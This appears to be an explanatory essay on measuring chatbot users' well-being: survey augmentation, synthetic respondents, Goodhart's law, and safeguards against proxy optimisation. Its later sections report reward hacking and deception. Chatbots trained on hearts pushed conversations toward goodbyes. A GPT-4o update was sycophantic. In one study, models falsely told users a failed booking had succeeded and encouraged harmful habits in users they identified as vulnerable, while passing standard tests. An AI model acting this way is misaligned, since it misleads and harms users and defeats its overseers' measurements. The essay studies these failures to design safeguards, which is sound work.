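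Linking a conversation to its consequences also means knowing what people did next. BITE reads the emails a user opens and records the websites they visit. It keeps the browsing history on the user's computer and asks permission to share it for one period at a time. Three of the eight participants still wanted finer control. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies collect as little as possible, and only from users who opt in. That is better for privacy, but people whose lives are going badly may be the least likely to sign up or reply, and the training data would then underrepresent those most at risk.

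The charge of paternalism is harder to answer, because any measure of well-being contains a view of how people should live. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them. The chatbot would briefly explain its objections, and users could always overrule it. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. A company could instead ask users whether they had made progress toward goals they set themselves, but these answers are harder to compare, and people might pick easy goals.

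Some critics would change only the product, for example its instructions, and not the model's training. Anderson and colleagues reply that if a model is trained to win approval, its instructions will keep working against that training. The trials don't settle this. Study mode, which consists of instructions, helped on one of two exams, and the UK trial's instructions about safety and actionable advice made no detectable difference to well-being, but neither trial compared instructions with training.

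The most serious obstacle is working out what caused a change in users' views or well-being. Akbulut and colleagues found that people's views of the chatbot changed over the five days mainly because they kept using it, whichever version they had. Without a control group, a company might have credited personalization with those changes. Asking users whether a piece of advice helped doesn't solve the problem. In the UK trial, people who followed advice about a problem said it had made them feel better, and their well-being rose more than that of people who hadn't followed it. But the same was true of people who followed suggestions about hobbies, so people who act on advice may be more likely to improve whatever the advice is. Random assignment would correct this error, but it gives only one comparison for each pair of chatbot versions, far too little to score individual replies.

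## Can AI predictions make surveys smaller?

Comparing two versions of a chatbot on an outcome survey takes thousands of completed questionnaires if the difference in outcomes is small. Language models can fill in the same questionnaires very cheaply, and some firms now sell these answers as a replacement for real ones. A more cautious proposal, which has much better support but saves less, is to keep surveying people and use predictions to make the results more precise.

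### Correcting predictions with real answers

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines a small survey with predictions for a much larger group. Suppose a company has answers *Y* from *n* people, and knows some background facts *X* about them and about *N* other users. A model *f* predicts anyone's answer from those facts. The estimated average is

average = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X*ⱼ) + (1/*n*) Σ [*Y*ᵢ − *f*(*X*ᵢ)].

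The first term is the average prediction for the *N* people the company didn't survey. The second is the model's average error among the *n* people the company did survey. If the model's predictions are too high, the second term is negative and lowers the estimate.

Suppose 500 users rate their lives at 6.5 out of 10 on average, and the model had predicted 6.9 for them. For 50,000 other users, it predicts 6.8. The estimate is 6.8 + (6.5 − 6.9) = 6.4. This is below the survey's 6.5 because the predictions suggest that the 500 were, by chance, slightly happier than users in general.

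If the predictions explain a share *R*² of the variance in people's answers and are on the right scale, the estimate's variance is

σ² [*R*²/*N* + (1 − *R*²)/*n*].

With *R*² at 0.5, this is σ² × (0.5/50,000 + 0.5/500), or about σ²/990, so the 500 answers are as informative as about 990 would be without predictions. With *R*² at 0.1, they are as informative as about 555. More predictions would barely help, since even an unlimited number would raise the 990 only to 1,000. The remaining uncertainty comes from the model's errors, and only more real answers can reduce it.

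The 500 respondents also have to represent the same population as the 50,000. PPI doesn't correct for people who choose not to answer, so the company would still need to weight the responses, as platforms do with item surveys.

### Gains in two large US surveys

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) tested this on 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey and 46 health questions from the National Health Interview Survey. The larger group was more than three million people in the American Community Survey, a government survey that records facts such as age, education, job and income but doesn't include these questions.

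Conventional statistical models trained on earlier years of each survey did best. For estimating averages, using their predictions was equivalent to having 12.2% more respondents on the health questions and 7.5% more on the opinion questions. For the best language models, which were given only a description of each person and the question, the equivalent increases were 2.6% and 2.8%.

Some answers were much easier to predict than others. The gain was over a third for self-rated health, but across several years it was typically only 4% to 6% for mental health. For measures of well-being it was mostly 8% or less. A company that knows only people's backgrounds should therefore expect gains near the bottom of the range when it measures well-being.

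Knowing more about people would improve predictions, but perhaps not enough to explain half the variance. Wei and Zhu cite the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's earlier lives to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best models explained about 23% of the variance in material hardship and less for the other five outcomes.

Language models have an advantage on new questions because they don't need past answers to them. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions were about as good as those of a conventional model trained on 1,000 answers. The conventional model was better when it was trained on 5,000 answers.

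### Replacing the respondents

A *synthetic respondent* is a language model that answers a survey as if it were a person with a given profile. If the profile comes from a real person, researchers often call the model a *digital twin*. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes an early success in which Park and colleagues used interviews to build twins of over 1,000 people. The twins matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

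Later tests have been less favourable. At the Pew Research Center, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result, found that synthetic answers came within about 2 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and on voting for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, they were off by as much as 12.8 points, according to Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*

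Adding synthetic respondents doesn't solve this. When Verasight increased their number from 500 to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Repeating the survey can also be misleading. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study that ran the same survey on meat alternatives in three weekly waves. The synthetic samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at matching people's answers.

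Synthetic answers also tend to vary too little and to be too consistent from one question to the next. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) warns that researchers who use them in a pilot study will overestimate effects. If the synthetic answers have half the spread of real answers, an effect measured in standard deviations looks twice as large. The researchers would then recruit too few people for the real trial.

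### Different tests for different uses

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, argue that no single score can establish whether synthetic answers are good enough. They propose three kinds of test and suggest using whichever ones the purpose requires:

- *Predictive validity*: do the answers match those of the particular people whose profiles the model received?
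- *Distributional validity*: do they have the right average, spread and shape?
- *Substantive validity*: do they show the right patterns, such as differences between age groups or countries?

They tested four language models on a 2024 survey about AI in the 27 countries of the European Union. The table shows the results for general attitudes to AI, measured on a scale from 1 to 4 among 10,935 people. It also includes results for a conventional model (a random forest) trained on real answers. The last two columns apply the PPI formula to their figures, assuming a very large group of other people.

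| Model | Error in average | Spread (real = 1) | Correlation with real answers | Gain in respondents from PPI | Gain after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 36% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.07 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 17% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.01 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.02 | 0.85 | 0.38 | −8% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.18 | 1.33 | 0.37 | −44% | 16% |

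GPT-4.1 mini would have been one of the better replacements for the survey here, because its predictions had nearly the right average and spread. But using them in PPI would have been slightly worse than using no predictions at all, because much of their variation was unrelated to how individuals really answered and added noise to the correction. The company can fix this by shrinking the predictions toward their average, using the real answers to estimate how much. After that, a model's usefulness depends only on how well its predictions correlate with the real answers, and the four models are nearly equal.

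The models did worse on specific uses of AI at work, such as monitoring employees or dismissing them automatically. All four underestimated support for these uses, by 0.26 to 0.69 points. On general attitudes, they ranked age and education groups almost correctly but exaggerated the differences between them, by a factor of more than three in the worst case.

### Predicting effects instead of averages

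To improve a system, a company needs to know how its changes affect people. A model can estimate the effect of a change by predicting outcomes for the old and new versions and taking the difference. Even small errors in these predictions can make the estimated effect badly wrong, unless the errors are the same for both versions and cancel out.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) compared accuracy in predicting individual answers with accuracy in estimating treatment effects. It used data from an experiment that tested 11 ways to change beliefs and behaviour about climate change on 59,508 people in 62 countries. On a 100-point scale, three language models' predictions of individual answers were off by about 25 points on average, almost the same as those of ordinary regressions. But their estimates of the treatment effects were off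 by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions.

Li and Ji then chose the prompt that gave the most realistic answers for the control group, as a company would have to do before it had any trial results. This prompt, which included examples from similar people, made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. The largest errors were for behaviour. The correlation between beliefs and actions was only 0.11 among real people but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers, so the model seems to have relied too much on people's beliefs to predict their actions. All three models were small and are now old. Newer ones may make smaller errors, but a company would still have to test their predicted effects separately.

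AI forecasts have done well at distinguishing stronger treatments from weaker ones. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 US survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. In the version later published in *Nature*, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, and combining the predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

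Models are less reliable at predicting how effects differ between situations or groups, which matters for personalization. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Training on past experiments can improve simulations. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, which improved the match with people's answers in unseen studies by 36%.

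The most recent test, Vivalt's (2026) *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used current models and a wider range of treatments. It gave the models the registered plans of studies, mostly randomized trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts about 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD from using the average effect in the other papers. The exaggeration had mostly gone, since real effects rose by 0.86 SD for every 1 SD increase in the forecast. For five of the six models tested, the 80% ranges contained the reported result about 80% of the time.

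This accuracy is impressive, but an error of 0.053 SD is about twice the effect that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found on polarization. Some of the error comes from noise in the trials, and forecasts may be closer for changes with small effects. But a forecast of zero would also have been close for the Challenge, and it wouldn't have helped anyone choose a ranker.

Even weak forecasts could be useful for deciding what to test. Suppose a company has 20 ideas for a feed, whose true effects on well-being have a spread of 0.03 SD, and its forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with those effects. The idea with the best forecast would be about 0.028 SD better than the average idea, before the company had surveyed anyone. With a correlation of 0.1, the advantage would be only 0.006 SD. The correlation could well be low, because it is harder to distinguish between 20 similar feeds than between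 a cash grant and a leaflet.

### Why each version needs its own answers

PPI corrects a model's average error, but a change to the system can change that error. Suppose a company predicts well-being from how people write to its chatbot. For the old version, the predictions and the survey answers both average 6.40. A new version has a more cheerful tone, and users reply more cheerfully, so the average prediction rises to 6.50, but their survey answers average 6.35. If the company assumes the error is still zero, it will report a gain of 0.10 points when its users are 0.05 points worse off.

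The company therefore has to survey some users of each version and correct each version's predictions separately:

effect = (predicted average, new − predicted average, old) + (average error, new − average error, old).

*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* develops this approach for randomized trials in which everyone has a predicted outcome but only some people have a measured one. If the trial's design meets certain stated conditions, the estimated effect is unbiased no matter how poor the predictions are. *Causal Judge Evaluation* addresses the same problem with an audit that collects fresh labels for each new policy.

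Predictions based only on people's backgrounds can't detect an effect, because in a randomized trial their averages differ between the arms only by chance. The whole effect appears in the prediction errors. The same is true of a digital twin built from an interview before the trial, because it has no information about how three months on the new feed affected the person. These predictions still make the estimate more precise, as a baseline survey does.

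### How much money and time this saves

Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD takes about 17,400 questionnaires per arm. PPI multiplies that number by 1 − *R*² when the company has predictions for a very large number of other users in each arm. At $10 a questionnaire, the savings would be:

| Predictions as good as | Variance explained | Questionnaires per arm | Saving for two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Zhu's average for opinions | 7% | 16,200 | $24,000 |
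| Wei and Zhu's average for health | 11% | 15,500 | $38,000 |
| The best result in the Fragile Families Challenge | 23% | 13,400 | $80,000 |
| A model that explains half the variance | 50% | 8,700 | $174,000 |

A baseline survey with a correlation of 0.5 explains 25% of the variance, so it would reduce the sample more than any of the first three, but the company would have to pay for a second round of answers. Combining a baseline survey with predictions from a person's background would save less than the sum of their separate savings, because her earlier answers already reflect much of what her background would predict. In Wei and Zhu's tests, the gains were smaller for regressions that already adjusted for age, sex, education and race, probably for the same reason.

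A company could spend the savings on testing more versions at once. If the predictions explained half the variance, it could test twice as many for the same money, but it would still be choosing between whole versions.

Making the survey smaller hardly shortens the delay. If recruiting people takes ten weeks, recruiting 7% fewer saves about five days, and the company still has to wait three months for their answers. Forecasts and synthetic respondents could give an answer the same day, but they skip the measurement, so a company that trained on them would be using another proxy.

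## What happens to a proxy once a system is trained to raise it?

A company can test a proxy, such as watch time, a surrogate index or an AI forecast, by checking whether it tracked the outcome in past experiments. But people designed the changes in those experiments, usually for a mix of reasons. A system trained on the proxy searches for anything that raises it, including changes nobody has tried.

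In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The damage from training a system to raise a proxy depends on the proxy's errors.

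### When the error is only noise

Suppose each possible version of a feed has a true value *V*, and the proxy *P* adds noise *N*, so that *P* = *V* + *N*. Value and noise are independent, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. Let

*k* = Var(*V*) / [Var(*V*) + Var(*N*)].

Then

cov(*V* − *kP*, *P*) = Var(*V*) − *k*[Var(*V*) + Var(*N*)] = 0.

For variables like these, zero covariance means independence. Whatever the proxy score is, *V* − *kP* therefore still averages zero, and the expected value at a score of *p* is

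E[*V* | *P* = *p*] = *kp* = *p* × Var(*V*) / [Var(*V*) + Var(*N*)].

If the two variances are equal, *k* is one half. A version that scores 2 has an expected value of 1, and luck accounts for the other 1. A company that launches the top scorer can expect to get less value than the score, but the top scorer is still its best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this *regressional Goodhart* and gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The company can correct for the shortfall by multiplying every score by *k*.

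### When the search finds an exception

The result changes if a few versions have very large errors. Suppose true value and noise each have a variance of 1, but each version has a one in 1,000 chance of being a trick, which scores 10 on the proxy and has a true value of −1. The company launches whichever version scores highest.

| Versions searched | Expected value, noise only | Expected value, with tricks |
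|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | −1.00 |

The tricks lower the correlation between proxy and value only from 0.71 to 0.68, so a test on past changes would hardly reveal them. They do little harm while people choose among a hundred ideas, but training searches far more options and will almost certainly find one of the tricks.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a general version of this. With normally distributed noise, the link between proxy and goal weakens very slowly as the search gets more selective. If very large errors are common enough, higher proxy scores eventually go with worse results. For that case, they suggest as a rough guide that a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 can be counterproductive for choosing anything narrower than about the top half of the options. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%.

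An action can also break the link between proxy and outcome. Sigerson and colleagues report an example from a workshop participant. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that raised engagement at 7 days also raised it at 60 days, presumably because they made the app more useful. A team that has to raise the 7-day figure could send everyone a notification every seven days, which would bring people back after a week without making the app more useful. The participant called this "metric gaming". The proxy could have passed every test on the old experiments, because none of them included such notifications.

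### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's AI assistant to earn "love" reactions, the heart emojis that users attach to about 0.1% of replies. The team chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. They trained a model to predict hearts and tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had trained directly for hearts. The predictions correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests.

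They then trained three chatbots on a reward that combined helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. Each chatbot answered at least a million user prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

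People often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The chatbots trained on hearts therefore tried to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye again and again to a user who was still typing.

For every 10,000 replies, that chatbot earned about 3 more hearts and said "bye" in about 200 more replies. The prediction model had correctly predicted that hearts would increase. But hearts became a less reliable sign of a good answer, and the 0.95 correlation had never measured that link. The helpfulness score is also a proxy, because it comes from a model trained on raters' choices.

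Another Meta team had a failure in which even the proxy's immediate target fell. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted to increase engagement, and the main reward came from a model that predicted which replies annotators would find engaging. On prompts from users, this reward model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But in a seven-day test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. On conversations from internal testers, the reward model had scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time, which could have served as a warning.

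*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained other models to score well on an imperfect copy of it, the proxy. The gold score rose at first, then fell as training continued. The paper warns that its curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

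The GPT‑4o update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, so the ratings may not be the only cause. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

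Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The thumbs ratings were also part of the reward, so they couldn't independently check it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have confirmed their suspicion.

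*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests an easy check to run before training. It proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the original model's highest-scoring answers. A developer could generate a batch of answers, score them and see whether the top scorers are more sycophantic than the rest. Meta might have spotted its problem by running the same check for goodbyes, but the check works only for faults that someone thinks to look for.

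### Learning which users to manipulate

A model can also learn to influence the person giving the rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

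In another setting, simulated users talked about problems such as drug use. Some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the habit, and their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't change.

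The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful helped in some settings. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

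All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. The models are old and small by current standards. The experiments show that ordinary training can lead a model to find and exploit a small vulnerable group if one exists. They don't measure how many such people use chatbots or how they rate answers.

Later evidence from real conversations makes the concern more plausible. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions. The most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

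This doesn't show that training on ratings caused the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite this kind of harm. Its choices were harmful about as often as answers picked at random, so it neither encouraged nor prevented the behaviour.

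### Is the survey itself safe?

If survey answers become the reward, training will favour anything that raises them, whether or not it improves people's lives. An outcome survey still seems harder to game than a thumbs-up, because people answer it after living with some of the consequences. In the simulated shopping experiments, later ratings were a better guide than immediate ones.

A system could change how people answer the survey. For example, a chatbot might learn to remind users of everything going well just before the questionnaire arrives. It could also leave them with false beliefs that they never discover. Sharma and colleagues found that users who had acted on a chatbot's words in ways that didn't fit their values, such as by sending a message it had drafted, often regretted it and gave low ratings. Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them, and their conversations got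 better ratings than average. A follow-up survey would therefore probably miss harm from false beliefs, even if it detected harm from actions that users regretted.

The system could also change who answers the survey. Suppose half of a company's users rate their lives 8 out of 10 and the other half 4, so the average is 6 and the SD is 2. If 6% of the unhappy half stop replying, the average rises to 6.06 although nobody is happier. That is 0.03 SD, as large as the whole effect the company in the first section hoped to find. A system could cause this rise without understanding it, just by annoying unhappy users slightly more than happy ones. The company can limit the damage by surveying people who have left and comparing response rates, but it would need a baseline survey to know how happy the missing people used to be.

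Finally, the system could change what people want. A feed that can't help someone find the close friendships she hopes for might lead her to expect less of her friends, which would raise her satisfaction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang built a simple simulation in which recommendations alter a user's preferences, and found that maximizing the measure could become harmful. Tests on old data can't reveal this, because the preferences in the data never change. But a good teacher also changes what students want, and a company couldn't distinguish that from lowered expectations using a satisfaction score. It could instead judge people's later lives against the goals they stated at the start, but then anyone who had changed her mind for good reasons would count as a failure.

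These risks are mostly theoretical for now. Williams and colleagues found that training over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and didn't significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with training over one or two steps. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long-term training improve.

### Keeping the survey out of training

One reply is that a slow survey is still useful as a test if the company never trains on it. People may misreport their well-being for many reasons, but training doesn't reward the system for making them do so. If the proxy rises and the survey result doesn't, the company learns that something is wrong.

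Choosing between versions by their survey results optimizes only weakly for those results. Suppose a company tests four versions a year with 2,000 answers each, and their true effects have a spread of 0.03 SD. On average, the winner will appear 0.039 SD better than a typical version but will actually be 0.025 SD better. This is regressional Goodhart again, and surveying a new sample about the winner would correct the estimate.

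If the company fits a surrogate index to survey answers and trains the system on that index, it indirectly brings the survey back into training, and the system may learn to do whatever makes people answer cheerfully. Surveying new people wouldn't reveal this, because the system would affect their answers in the same way. To check for it, the company would need to keep a different kind of outcome out of training, such as exam results for a tutor or, for a well-being app, reports from users' friends who agree to take part.

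### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh calibration | A proxy that no longer predicts the outcome for the new version | New outcome data for each major version | Flaws in the outcome measure |
| Outcomes reserved for testing | Gains in the proxy that don't help people | A full trial, and data the company can't train on | Harms too small for the trial to detect |
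| Permanent holdout | Harm that builds up over years | A second system, and users who miss improvements | Which change caused the harm |
| Limits on optimization | Tricks far from the system's earlier behaviour | Some real improvements | Tricks close to its earlier behaviour |
| Several independent measures | Tricks that fool only one measure | More data, and decisions when measures disagree | Errors that all the measures share |

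Nie and colleagues show how quickly a proxy can become inaccurate. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices in 72.5% of that month's comparisons but only 57.2% of October's, when guessing would have given 50%. Adding October's data restored the figure to 72.1%. Annotators can supply such comparisons quickly, but recalibrating against a three-month survey would take at least three months, and the company would have to keep the version unchanged while it waited.

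In RLHF, the usual limit on optimization is a penalty for drifting from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can work well if very large errors in the reward are rare enough. If they aren't, a model can earn an enormous reward while being no more useful than the original. Such errors seemed to be rare enough in the reward models the paper measured, but it warns that this may not be true of future rewards. Meta's chatbots trained to earn hearts had such a penalty and still learned to say goodbye, because a farewell is a small departure from normal behaviour. Reducing the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 did more than the penalty. It cut the loss of helpfulness from 16% to 4%, but also removed about two thirds of the extra hearts.

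After version 12 failed, Nie and colleagues decided to keep the reward model's preference for each new version below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Later versions increased engagement again. But the threshold is based on a single failure, and it protects engagement, which is only a proxy for whether the chatbot is good for people. The team also did not train directly on predicted thumbs-up. Users rarely give a clarifying question a thumbs-up, so a model trained on those predictions would favour long answers over asking what the user meant.

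Using several measures works better if a bad score on any one of them is enough to reject a version. Suppose the company in the earlier example adds a second proxy that is equally noisy but that the trick doesn't inflate. The trick scores 10 on the first proxy and about −1 on the second, for an average of 4.5. The best of 1,000 versions without the trick averages about 4.0, so the company would still choose the trick if it went by the average. If it instead rejects any version with a negative score on either proxy, it will usually reject the trick. Similarly, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

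A permanent holdout is the only one of these safeguards that can keep measuring effects for years. It can also include people whom shorter tests leave out. Sigerson and colleagues note that short experiments over-represent very active users and can miss anyone who doesn't open the app during the test.

These checks help only if a bad result can stop a launch. OpenAI's expert testers warned it about the update, but it released the update anyway because the A/B test looked good. It has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good.
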